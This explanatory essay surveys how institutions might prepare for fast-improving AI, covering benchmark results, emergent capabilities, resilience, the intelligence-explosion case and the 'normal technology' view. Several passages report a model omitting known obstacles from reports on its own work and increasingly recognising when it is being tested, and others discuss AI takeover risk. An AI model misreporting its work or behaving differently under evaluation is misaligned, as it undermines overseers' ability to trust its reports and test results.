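# How societies can prepare for surprising outcomes as AI improves rapidly from one generation to the next

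## What strange outcomes and preparation mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Companies now replace their frontier models every few months, and a new model generation (a release, or family of releases, that becomes the new frontier) often has abilities its predecessor lacked. Schools, courts, regulators and employers plan over years, so they keep meeting abilities, model behaviour and social effects they hadn't planned for. People who study the problem disagree about whether to prepare by forecasting the surprises, preventing them, or building institutions that can withstand surprises nobody foresaw.

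### How models are made and replaced

A general-purpose AI model learns from examples, rather than from programmers writing out what it should know. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this process. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights or parameters. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers. They then connect it to tools such as a web browser and release it. Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight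 model, and its developer cannot recall it afterwards.

Developers choose the data, computing power and rewards used to train a model, but not the abilities that result. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup.

Until a few years ago, most improvement in AI came from larger pre-training runs. More of it now comes from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and developers can change both without starting from scratch. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the new model's standard prices as 20% lower. A school district that started a one-term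 review of the September model would have finished it after the model had been superseded.

### Why abilities, use and consequences arrive at different times

A capability is something a model can do when somebody uses it well, even if nobody has tried it yet. Diffusion is the spread of that capability from its developer to many users and into everyday work. Social effects follow once enough people have changed what they do, which can be months or many years after the model's release.

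Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes this order of events from inside Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. He went on paternity leave in November 2025, and by the time he came back in late February, the company had released Claude Opus 4.6. Some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their days assigning work to the model and checking the results. Hiring then changed too. Some teams expected to recruit a different number of people, and the company began to look for early-career staff who had grown up with the technology. Clark also remarks that much of the rest of the world seems to be in denial about what AI can do, but this judgement should carry less weight because he co-founded the company whose product he is describing. His account of the changes inside Anthropic is more useful, because its staff had every advantage in adopting the model and still needed some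 weeks or months to reorganise around it.

Elsewhere the lag is longer and much less even. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries more than half the population used AI by early 2026, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. AI capabilities can also spread faster than their developer wants. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A company's capabilities may therefore appear in other people's models even if it keeps its weights secret. People disagree about how long this takes for a dangerous capability, an interval sometimes called the adaptation buffer.

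### The size of a recent jump

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two benchmarks that measure very different things show how much the best models improved within about a year.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so stored knowledge helps little. Later levels combine what the player worked out in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with humans who are also seeing the game for the first time, so a model that finishes by trying everything scores badly. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under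 1% in March 2026.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | under 1% | no score |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from a statement by the foundation that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes. The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup used for Astra, it carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The adapted setup preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories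 instead of cutting them off. (OpenAI ran the adapted test itself in July.)

People have disagreed about whether the right-hand column is fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use the adapter. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, had earlier accepted settings that are available to all of a company's customers and not designed for the benchmark, provided that testers publish the settings and the cost. Fairness matters a good deal for ranking companies but less for preparation, since people outside the laboratory will run a model in whatever arrangement works best. In July the same model scored 7.8% or 38.3% depending on its memory, and an official who looked only at the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

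Even a perfect score has limits, because the puzzles are closed and fully predictable worlds, unlike everyday work, as the foundation points out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to that work. It collects 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, receives the original brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

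In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with a client along the way, and jobs whose results take time to show, so the score does not mean AI can replace 41% of freelancers. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the adapted games, reached only about 21%, so extrapolating from one benchmark to the other would have been wrong by a wide margin.

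### Four kinds of strange outcome

An outcome is strange when the people responsible had not allowed for it, not merely when a score rises. Such outcomes can arise in several ways.

A capability can arrive earlier than expected. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not yet perform, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Many people had supposed that a machine might solve it one day, but they expected it to take longer.

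A model can also develop a capability that nobody was looking for. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test whether a model could form a working picture of an unfamiliar game. When ARC Prize's testers studied GPT-6 Astra's attempts, they found it had also invented a private shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning its moves. The shorthand was harmless and probably helped, but no part of the score depends on notation, so the testers learned of it only because they examined how the model played as well as how many actions it took.

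AI models can behave in ways their makers did not intend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in detail. In those tests, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes every other test result less useful.

Finally, some social effects do not fit any institution's existing categories. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. According to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster, the rules allow the institute to give the prize to one person or divide it among several, but do not mention AI. They also rest on the assumption that a solution may take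 a century, so two years of checking is no great delay. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the money, so the gap in the rules matters little in this case. Clark describes a more ordinary example inside Anthropic, where staff are improvising ways to show how much of a document the company's model wrote and how much of it the sender is prepared to stand behind.

### Unlikely events and undescribed ones

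Events that people think unlikely pose a different problem from events that nobody has described. A forecaster can estimate the probability that an AI system will solve one of the Clay problems by 2030. Even a 3% estimate lets an insurer set a price and gives a government a reason to decide who would act. If nobody has described an event, a forecaster can only estimate the chance of a broader class of events, such as a serious failure missing from the current list. That estimate offers little guidance about what to buy or whom to train.

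The boundary is blurry in practice. A behaviour can be unintended and still be familiar. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly telling tests apart from real use, nine months before OpenAI saw more of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. An event can also be familiar while its cause is new. In early December 2026, after a series of advances in code-breaking, US government agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Cryptographers had described the failure of ordinary encryption many times, but usually with a quantum computer as the cause. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, takes the episode as a warning that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", though he notes that the situation was not yet clear. If he is right, organisations will have to use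 a plan made for one threat against another, and those that started on it early will benefit.

### Resilience, and what it is not

People usually mean this kind of usefulness across causes when they speak of resilience. Bengio and colleagues call a society resilient if it can resist a shock, absorb what gets through, recover afterwards and adapt so that the next one does less harm. A hospital, for example, can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, which makes a break-in less likely. It can absorb an attack by dividing its network into sections, so that the wards keep working while one part is down. Copies of its data stored offline allow it to recover without paying a ransom. The wider system adapts when the hospital reports the incident to a body that can change the rules for other hospitals.

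Definitions of resilience vary. Bengio and colleagues leave out "resist" in their own glossary, while *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes withstanding shocks, adapting and recovering. The choice matters because a definition that includes resistance also covers measures that make a shock less likely, which overlap with prevention. It is clearest to use "prevention" only for steps that act on the AI itself: not training a model, not releasing it, or limiting who can use it. Resilience then covers what the rest of society does on the assumption that some of those steps will fail.

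Preparation is different from prediction, which is a claim about what will happen and when. A society can predict a shock correctly and still do nothing about it. It can also prepare without a prediction, since offline backups work just as well after an attack nobody foresaw.

Adaptation, in the sense that matters most for AI policy, means changes in society that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. For example, companies that make DNA to order adapt by screening orders for dangerous sequences, since AI models might help a novice design one. Somebody has to identify a capability before anyone can adapt to it. Resilience doesn't require this, so it can help with surprises nobody has described, but for the same reason it is hard to say when a society has enough of it.

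RAND wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy. It considers it a failure to do nothing, as governments did with social media, or to wait and see, as they have done with AI. The case for resilience rests more on experience with other shocks than with AI. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. They also describe how weakness in one place can waste strength in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

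People hold four competing views on how to prepare. Those who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply, want to start now on decisions that there would be no time to make if a century's worth of change happened in a decade. Those who expect AI to spread only as fast as human organisations can adopt it would rather strengthen the ordinary institutions that already deal with accidents, crime and economic change. Others accept that dangerous capabilities will spread sooner or later, and want to use the time before then to build specific defences. Opponents of all three approaches argue that society cannot adapt safely to the most advanced AI at the speed it is now developing, and that governments should slow its development or keep most people from having it.

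## The case for preparing now for a century of change in a decade

The most urgent case for preparation comes from people who expect AI to take over most research work, including research on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who work at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI, make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that once AI can do the intellectual part of research as well as people can, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments, courts and voters would then face many decisions that are hard to undo, while thinking no faster than they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and think it may well begin within a decade.

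### How research could speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. On the trends they found in early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies of an equally good model every year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or about 600 times the 4% annual growth in the number of human researchers.

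While AI does only a small share of the world's research, even 25-fold annual growth in its work adds little to the total. That growth starts to matter once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. Suppose people and AI each do 100 units of work that year. A year later, people do 104 and AI does 2,500, so total research has risen thirteenfold, compared with 4% for human research alone.

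The trends might not last. In the paper's conservative case, training runs stop growing at that point because electricity runs short, and other improvements slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

Progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort, though. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results, and each discovery leaves harder ones behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a standard economic model that includes both effects:

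g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up work only about thirtyfold. With S growing at 4% a year, technology settles at 1.25% annual growth. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. Research effort would have to jump about 21-fold to reach the new rate and then grow by 40% a year to hold it, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over ten years. In the conservative case, research effort increases ten-million-fold, which in this model is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

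AI doesn't have to improve itself for any of this to happen. If it does, progress could be even faster, because better AI would write better AI software, which would in turn write better software. This loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Most inventions don't meet that condition. The photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the odds that AI software meets the condition are about even.

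According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but gains from newer systems are probably getting close. If recent returns held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, then within a year and a half, a year of AI progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Models of research progress that only count researchers imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The 25-fold figure has the same weakness, since more copies of an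 AI system don't help with a task that none of them can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to become more capable as well as more numerous, and therefore think their figure is too low.

Industry would speed up later, because people would have to build the first capable robots. At present, a manufacturer who doubles the machines without doubling the workers gets less than twice the output. If robots did the work, factories could build more factories and the robots to run them. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and owners devoted three quarters of their capacity to making copies, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill called this industrial loop more likely than the software one, because two factories clearly make about twice as much as one.

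### A century between 1925 and 1935

To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course given only 24 hours to decide.

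Arms control would have had just as little time. The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts who may have such weapons, in 1968. At ten times the speed, those 23 years would have been 2.3 years, and the Soviet Union would have tested its own bomb about five months after the Americans instead of four years.

A century of change in a decade would be hard to handle because people would still need just as long to learn, argue and sleep. If everything sped up equally, they would notice no difference except the dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables add to the delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced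 its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. The idea of a century compressed into a decade shouldn't be taken literally, since armies and ships wouldn't have moved ten times as fast either. It is most realistic for events such as the discovery of fission, where the slow part was working something out.

### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. On their scale, 0% is immediate, painless human extinction and 100% is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to bring about the best outcome. If the future is worth 50% on average, a decision that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of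 extinction lowers the expected value by 0.1% on this scale, just enough for the development to qualify.

Nobody can measure the future this precisely, and people with different values would place the same society at different points on the scale. The definition is still useful because it covers more than the end of civilisation. For instance, it also covers a technology that might let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources.

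The grand challenges include the risk that AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans, and the risk that some people use AI to take control from others. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can desert, and an automated army would remove that check. New weapons could also become very cheap and easy to hide. Ten billion beetle-sized drones, more than one for each person alive, would fit in a large aircraft hangar. A challenge that sounds more remote is deciding what rights AI systems have if they deserve moral consideration. Giving each copy one vote, for example, would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

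A commenter on the online announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that an AI takeover outweighs everything else on the list, because the other problems disappear if humans lose control. Moorhouse replied that somebody who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value work against it 60 times as much as somebody who puts it at 1%. Other preparations matter only if there is no takeover, so the first person should value them about 0.4 times as much as the second (40/99). This assumes that an extra hour of work achieves as much in either area. For the commenter, who put the risk at about 90%, the figure falls to a tenth. The value of the other preparations therefore depends heavily on the chance of takeover, about which people disagree enormously.

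### What can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would leave most of these problems to it. They argue that if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, it can solve them, and that if it isn't, earlier work on problems other than alignment will have been wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand.

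Societies have reason to act now, rather than wait for AI's help, if a problem is likely to arrive before AI can help with it or if the chance to act will disappear before then.

| Challenge | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A human seizure of power | No | Weaker AI may be enough, and the winners would control what comes next |
| AI that distorts public reasoning | No | It may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
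| Ownership of resources in space | No | Rules written now may set lasting precedents |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, so a few experts may be enough for now |

Societies can lose the chance to act for several reasons. Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027. Training officials and negotiating treaties take years, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormously richer world to a 20% chance of controlling all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has little reason to share.

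This reasoning is more persuasive for seizures of power than for rules about space. A group that used AI to take over a government could stop anyone from later using better AI to undo the damage. A bad treaty on asteroid mining would be hard to change, but people with much better advisers and far more wealth might well be able to change it.

### The preparations they recommend

Many of the recommendations would improve decisions whatever problems arise. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and advise officials, and governments to remove the procurement and secrecy rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. Developers should also decide in advance how a model behaves in unusual, high-stakes situations, such as when a US president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution. AI researchers could form a union and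 refuse to work for companies or governments that violate agreed limits. They would have to do this soon, because they will lose their bargaining power once AI can replace them.

The more specific proposals concern space and AI systems that might be conscious. States could agree to require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System, or to limit claims on resources in space, with the limits taking effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Lawmakers could consider giving such AI systems a right to leave certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded.

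If AI progresses in small steps, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend agreeing in advance on an observable event that would trigger a planned response, such as the automation of half the labour of machine learning researchers. *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) builds a plan around such a trigger. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month and convene an international convention. If AI were already advancing ten times as fast as today, the pause would hold back as much progress as AI now makes in ten months, but diplomats would still have only one month to negotiate.

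Choosing a measurable trigger is harder than it sounds. Clark's colleagues at Anthropic leave most of their coding to Claude, but whether they have already automated half their labour depends on whether one counts lines of code, hours or decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the explosion. One of their suggestions is to start it earlier, because faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden leap later. The commenter who worried about takeover called this reckless, because nobody knows at what point AI will begin to improve itself. The objection is strong because the proposal requires developers to approach that point slowly without knowing where it is.

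### Clark's challenge: how could the world stay normal?

In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, Clark reached a similar conclusion from his experience using AI. He asked a model to make graphs from the papers he had covered in almost ten years of writing a newsletter about AI research. He then turned the method into a reusable procedure and asked for 20 more. The model read a few hundred papers and did in minutes what would have taken him weeks. In an experiment at Anthropic, one person directed nine AI agents doing research. Clark says the way people work at Anthropic changes radically every three or four months.

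He challenged his listeners, "Tell me how the world stays normal." His most conservative answer was that large parts of the economy will change profoundly within years. If AI begins to design its successors, he expects that things that once took ten years will take one, the same compression that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

Clark writes that people can "explore the future", by accepting that models will keep improving and deciding what they want from them, or "retreat from the present", by dismissing the technology until they have to react to it. He compares retreating to the way societies acted too late against COVID-19, when cases were growing exponentially. The comparison is a good argument for acting early on a trend whose consequences are known. But more infections lead fairly directly to more hospital patients, while a higher benchmark score doesn't lead directly to any particular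 change in society.

His challenge also puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects less change. Moorhouse, answering the commenter on takeover, explained why that can mislead. Someone can doubt that dolphins will run the world in 2050 without describing 2050 in detail. People who expect AI to spread slowly can accept Clark's account of Anthropic and still think most organisations will take decades to change that much.

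### Could bottlenecks prevent the compression?

Economists have long observed that slow parts of an economy can hold back fast ones. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains that weak innovation in one sector can limit every sector that depends on it, and that research has been giving smaller returns in fields from computer chips to farming. If people have already made the easy discoveries, AI may not keep speeding up growth for long. Even Amodei, who runs Anthropic and expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, allows in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the physical world may hold it back.

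MacAskill and Moorhouse already include diminishing returns in their model. On physical limits, they argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields rather than on the slowest one. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physics waited for a new accelerator. Where experiments are scarce, AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the best ones and analysing the results. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, and robots could eventually run more physical experiments.

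If thinking accounts for 70% of research, and the equipment and physical labour that account for the rest never grow, they estimate that the increase in thinking needed for a century in a decade rises from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold, still far below ten million. But this version of the model assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote, they test a harsher version, in which many experiments have to follow one another and extra researchers soon add very little. A ten-million-fold increase then still produces slightly more than the required speed, but only if discoveries don't get harder to make. They accept that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. The disagreement therefore depends less on how much AI thinking there will be than on how far it can replace waiting for experimental results.

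AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't tell us much about whether a century of change could happen in a decade, because mathematics needs hardly any experiments. Faster drug approvals or materials testing would be better evidence. MacAskill said in the interview that he did not know how much the world would change if AI knew all of mathematics, and guessed that it might matter less than the invention of the atomic bomb. He also described a study of how diet affects lifespan that would ideally take 70 years. More intelligence could improve the study's design, but the researchers would still have to wait for the participants to grow old.

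Institutions can also cause delays, sometimes deliberately. MacAskill thinks one of the best arguments against his view is that the world may choose to hold AI back. After a Chinese scientist edited the genes of twin girls, people around the world objected and he went to prison, although no world government existed to forbid the work. MacAskill expects such restraint to weaken as the rewards for abandoning it grow, especially if many countries could build factories that copy themselves.

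Slow institutions give society time to prepare only when they delay a technology's effects. A drug regulator that takes years to approve a medicine does this, but a court or treaty body that takes years to respond to a cyberweapon delays only the response. Bottlenecks could therefore make the next decade less transformative than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect and still let software-based threats arrive much sooner than new medicines.

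### Preparing for what nobody can imagine

One objection to planning for a compressed century is that societies can't prepare for challenges they can't foresee. In 1925 physicists were 13 years away from discovering fission, so no diplomat could have drafted a treaty to control nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many of the following century's main challenges were "not even close to foreseeable". They expect an intelligence explosion to bring unforeseeable challenges too, and think that technologies nobody has imagined may outnumber those on their list.

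They favour measures that improve decisions in many areas, specific steps that look good across many possible futures, and institutions that can revise their views quickly. Moorhouse added in the comments that he would rather a competent, well-prepared society kept making unforeseen discoveries than stopped indefinitely. But he would prefer stopping to having a badly prepared society make many such discoveries at once.

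This answer works well for the general measures. A government in 1925 could have hired scientific advisers and practised making decisions quickly, and both would have helped in 1945. The answer works less well for detailed rules about space or digital minds, which depend on guessing correctly what the problem will look like.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much preparation would waste little if an intelligence explosion never comes, and they compare it to buying home insurance before there is smoke in the kitchen. That is true of training civil servants, but getting some of the other measures wrong could do serious harm. They admit, for example, that giving AI systems certain rights could make it easier for those systems to take power. Better advice and faster, more competent agencies carry much less of this risk, and they would be useful even to people who expect no explosion.

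## The case for strengthening ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they want governments to prepare. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that new abilities change society by themselves. People first have to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. That took decades with earlier technologies, and regulators, courts and employers can influence the outcome along the way. On this view, preparing for AI mostly means making familiar institutions work better.

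### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique, such as the language model, that gives computers new abilities. An application is a product built on a method. Adoption is the decision to use the product, and as adoption spreads, firms and laws may have to change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan split adoption in two, because people often start using a tool long before anyone reorganises work around it.

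| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Generating current | Language models | Hardware, cost, neglect of unfashionable ideas |
| Applications | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Unreliability, unwritten knowledge, costly errors |
| Early adoption | A generator in place of the steam engine | Engineers who supervise agents | Habits, training, safety rules |
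| Adaptation | Factories laid out around production lines | Perhaps software made for each team | Reorganising firms, changing laws |

Factory owners who only replaced steam with electricity gained little. The gains came when they sent power wherever it was needed and redesigned the whole building, which also meant hiring, training and supervising people differently. Productivity did not clearly rise until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

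Applications lag behind methods when mistakes can do serious damage. The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But each round had to be safe enough for real roads, so the process took over two decades. Benchmarks tend not to measure this gap. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law far more than the skills a lawyer uses with clients.

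Safety concerns also slow adoption. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

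Even where safety matters less, many people try AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing the release of a model with its widespread use. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

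The evidence for slow adoption is strongest where errors are dangerous or many people have to change together, and weaker for students and freelancers, who can change how they work without asking anyone.

### Why they don't plan for a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, usually by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this scenario because they think many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, not because they expect progress to stall. For example, new medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and a model can't shorten those trials by rewriting its own code. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that faster progress in some fields could make up for slower progress in others. But their calculation measures technological progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect much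 of the delay to come afterwards, when people try to put a technology to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, rather than with people who don't. They expect AI alone to pull far ahead in relatively few tasks, such as chess, where fast calculation is decisive. They also make two testable predictions: that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, disputes both predictions but concedes that they are probably closer to right about the labour market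 in 2035.

Their last reason is about how far ahead people can plan. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial society, but not for computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise prepare for the next stage of AI and reconsider when it arrives. This works only if that stage lasts long enough for people to make new plans, which their opponents deny. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its forecasters expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome the supposed limits. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

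### Where ordinary regulation has worked

Companies in many industries have competed by neglecting safety, from steamboats to meatpacking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they did so because other people bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear them. Self-driving cars are their best recent example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

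After a car crash, people can usually find out whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do. Regulators were slow to act on these algorithms, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to collect evidence early, for instance by requiring companies to report failures and by protecting whistleblowers.

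### Misuse doesn't wait for diffusion

Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on resilience and on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance), so people can accept their view of the economy and still reject their view of safety.

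Supporters of this approach want the main defences against AI misuse to sit outside the model. Suppose a criminal who wants to steal an employee's password asks a model to summarise some public profiles, then to write a friendly email. Each task is harmless on its own, and only the criminal's own software combines them into an attack. The model can't distinguish his request from an honest business's, and it would be useless to those businesses if it refused to write persuasive emails. Email filters and browsers that block fake websites can stop the attack no matter who wrote the message. Screening DNA orders is a similar defence against biological weapons.

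Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on similar defences if an AI system pursued the wrong goals. They also expect organisations to try out AI systems on less important work before trusting them with serious decisions. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down. But these trials are a weaker safeguard if models can tell when people are testing them, as GPT-6.2 Astra increasingly seems to do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings.

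Narayanan and Kapoor regard most of the resilience measures they recommend as worth taking whether AI progress turns out fast or slow. These include technical expertise in government, early warning systems and better AI tools for defenders. Other measures, such as releasing open-weight models, would help if AI develops like a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

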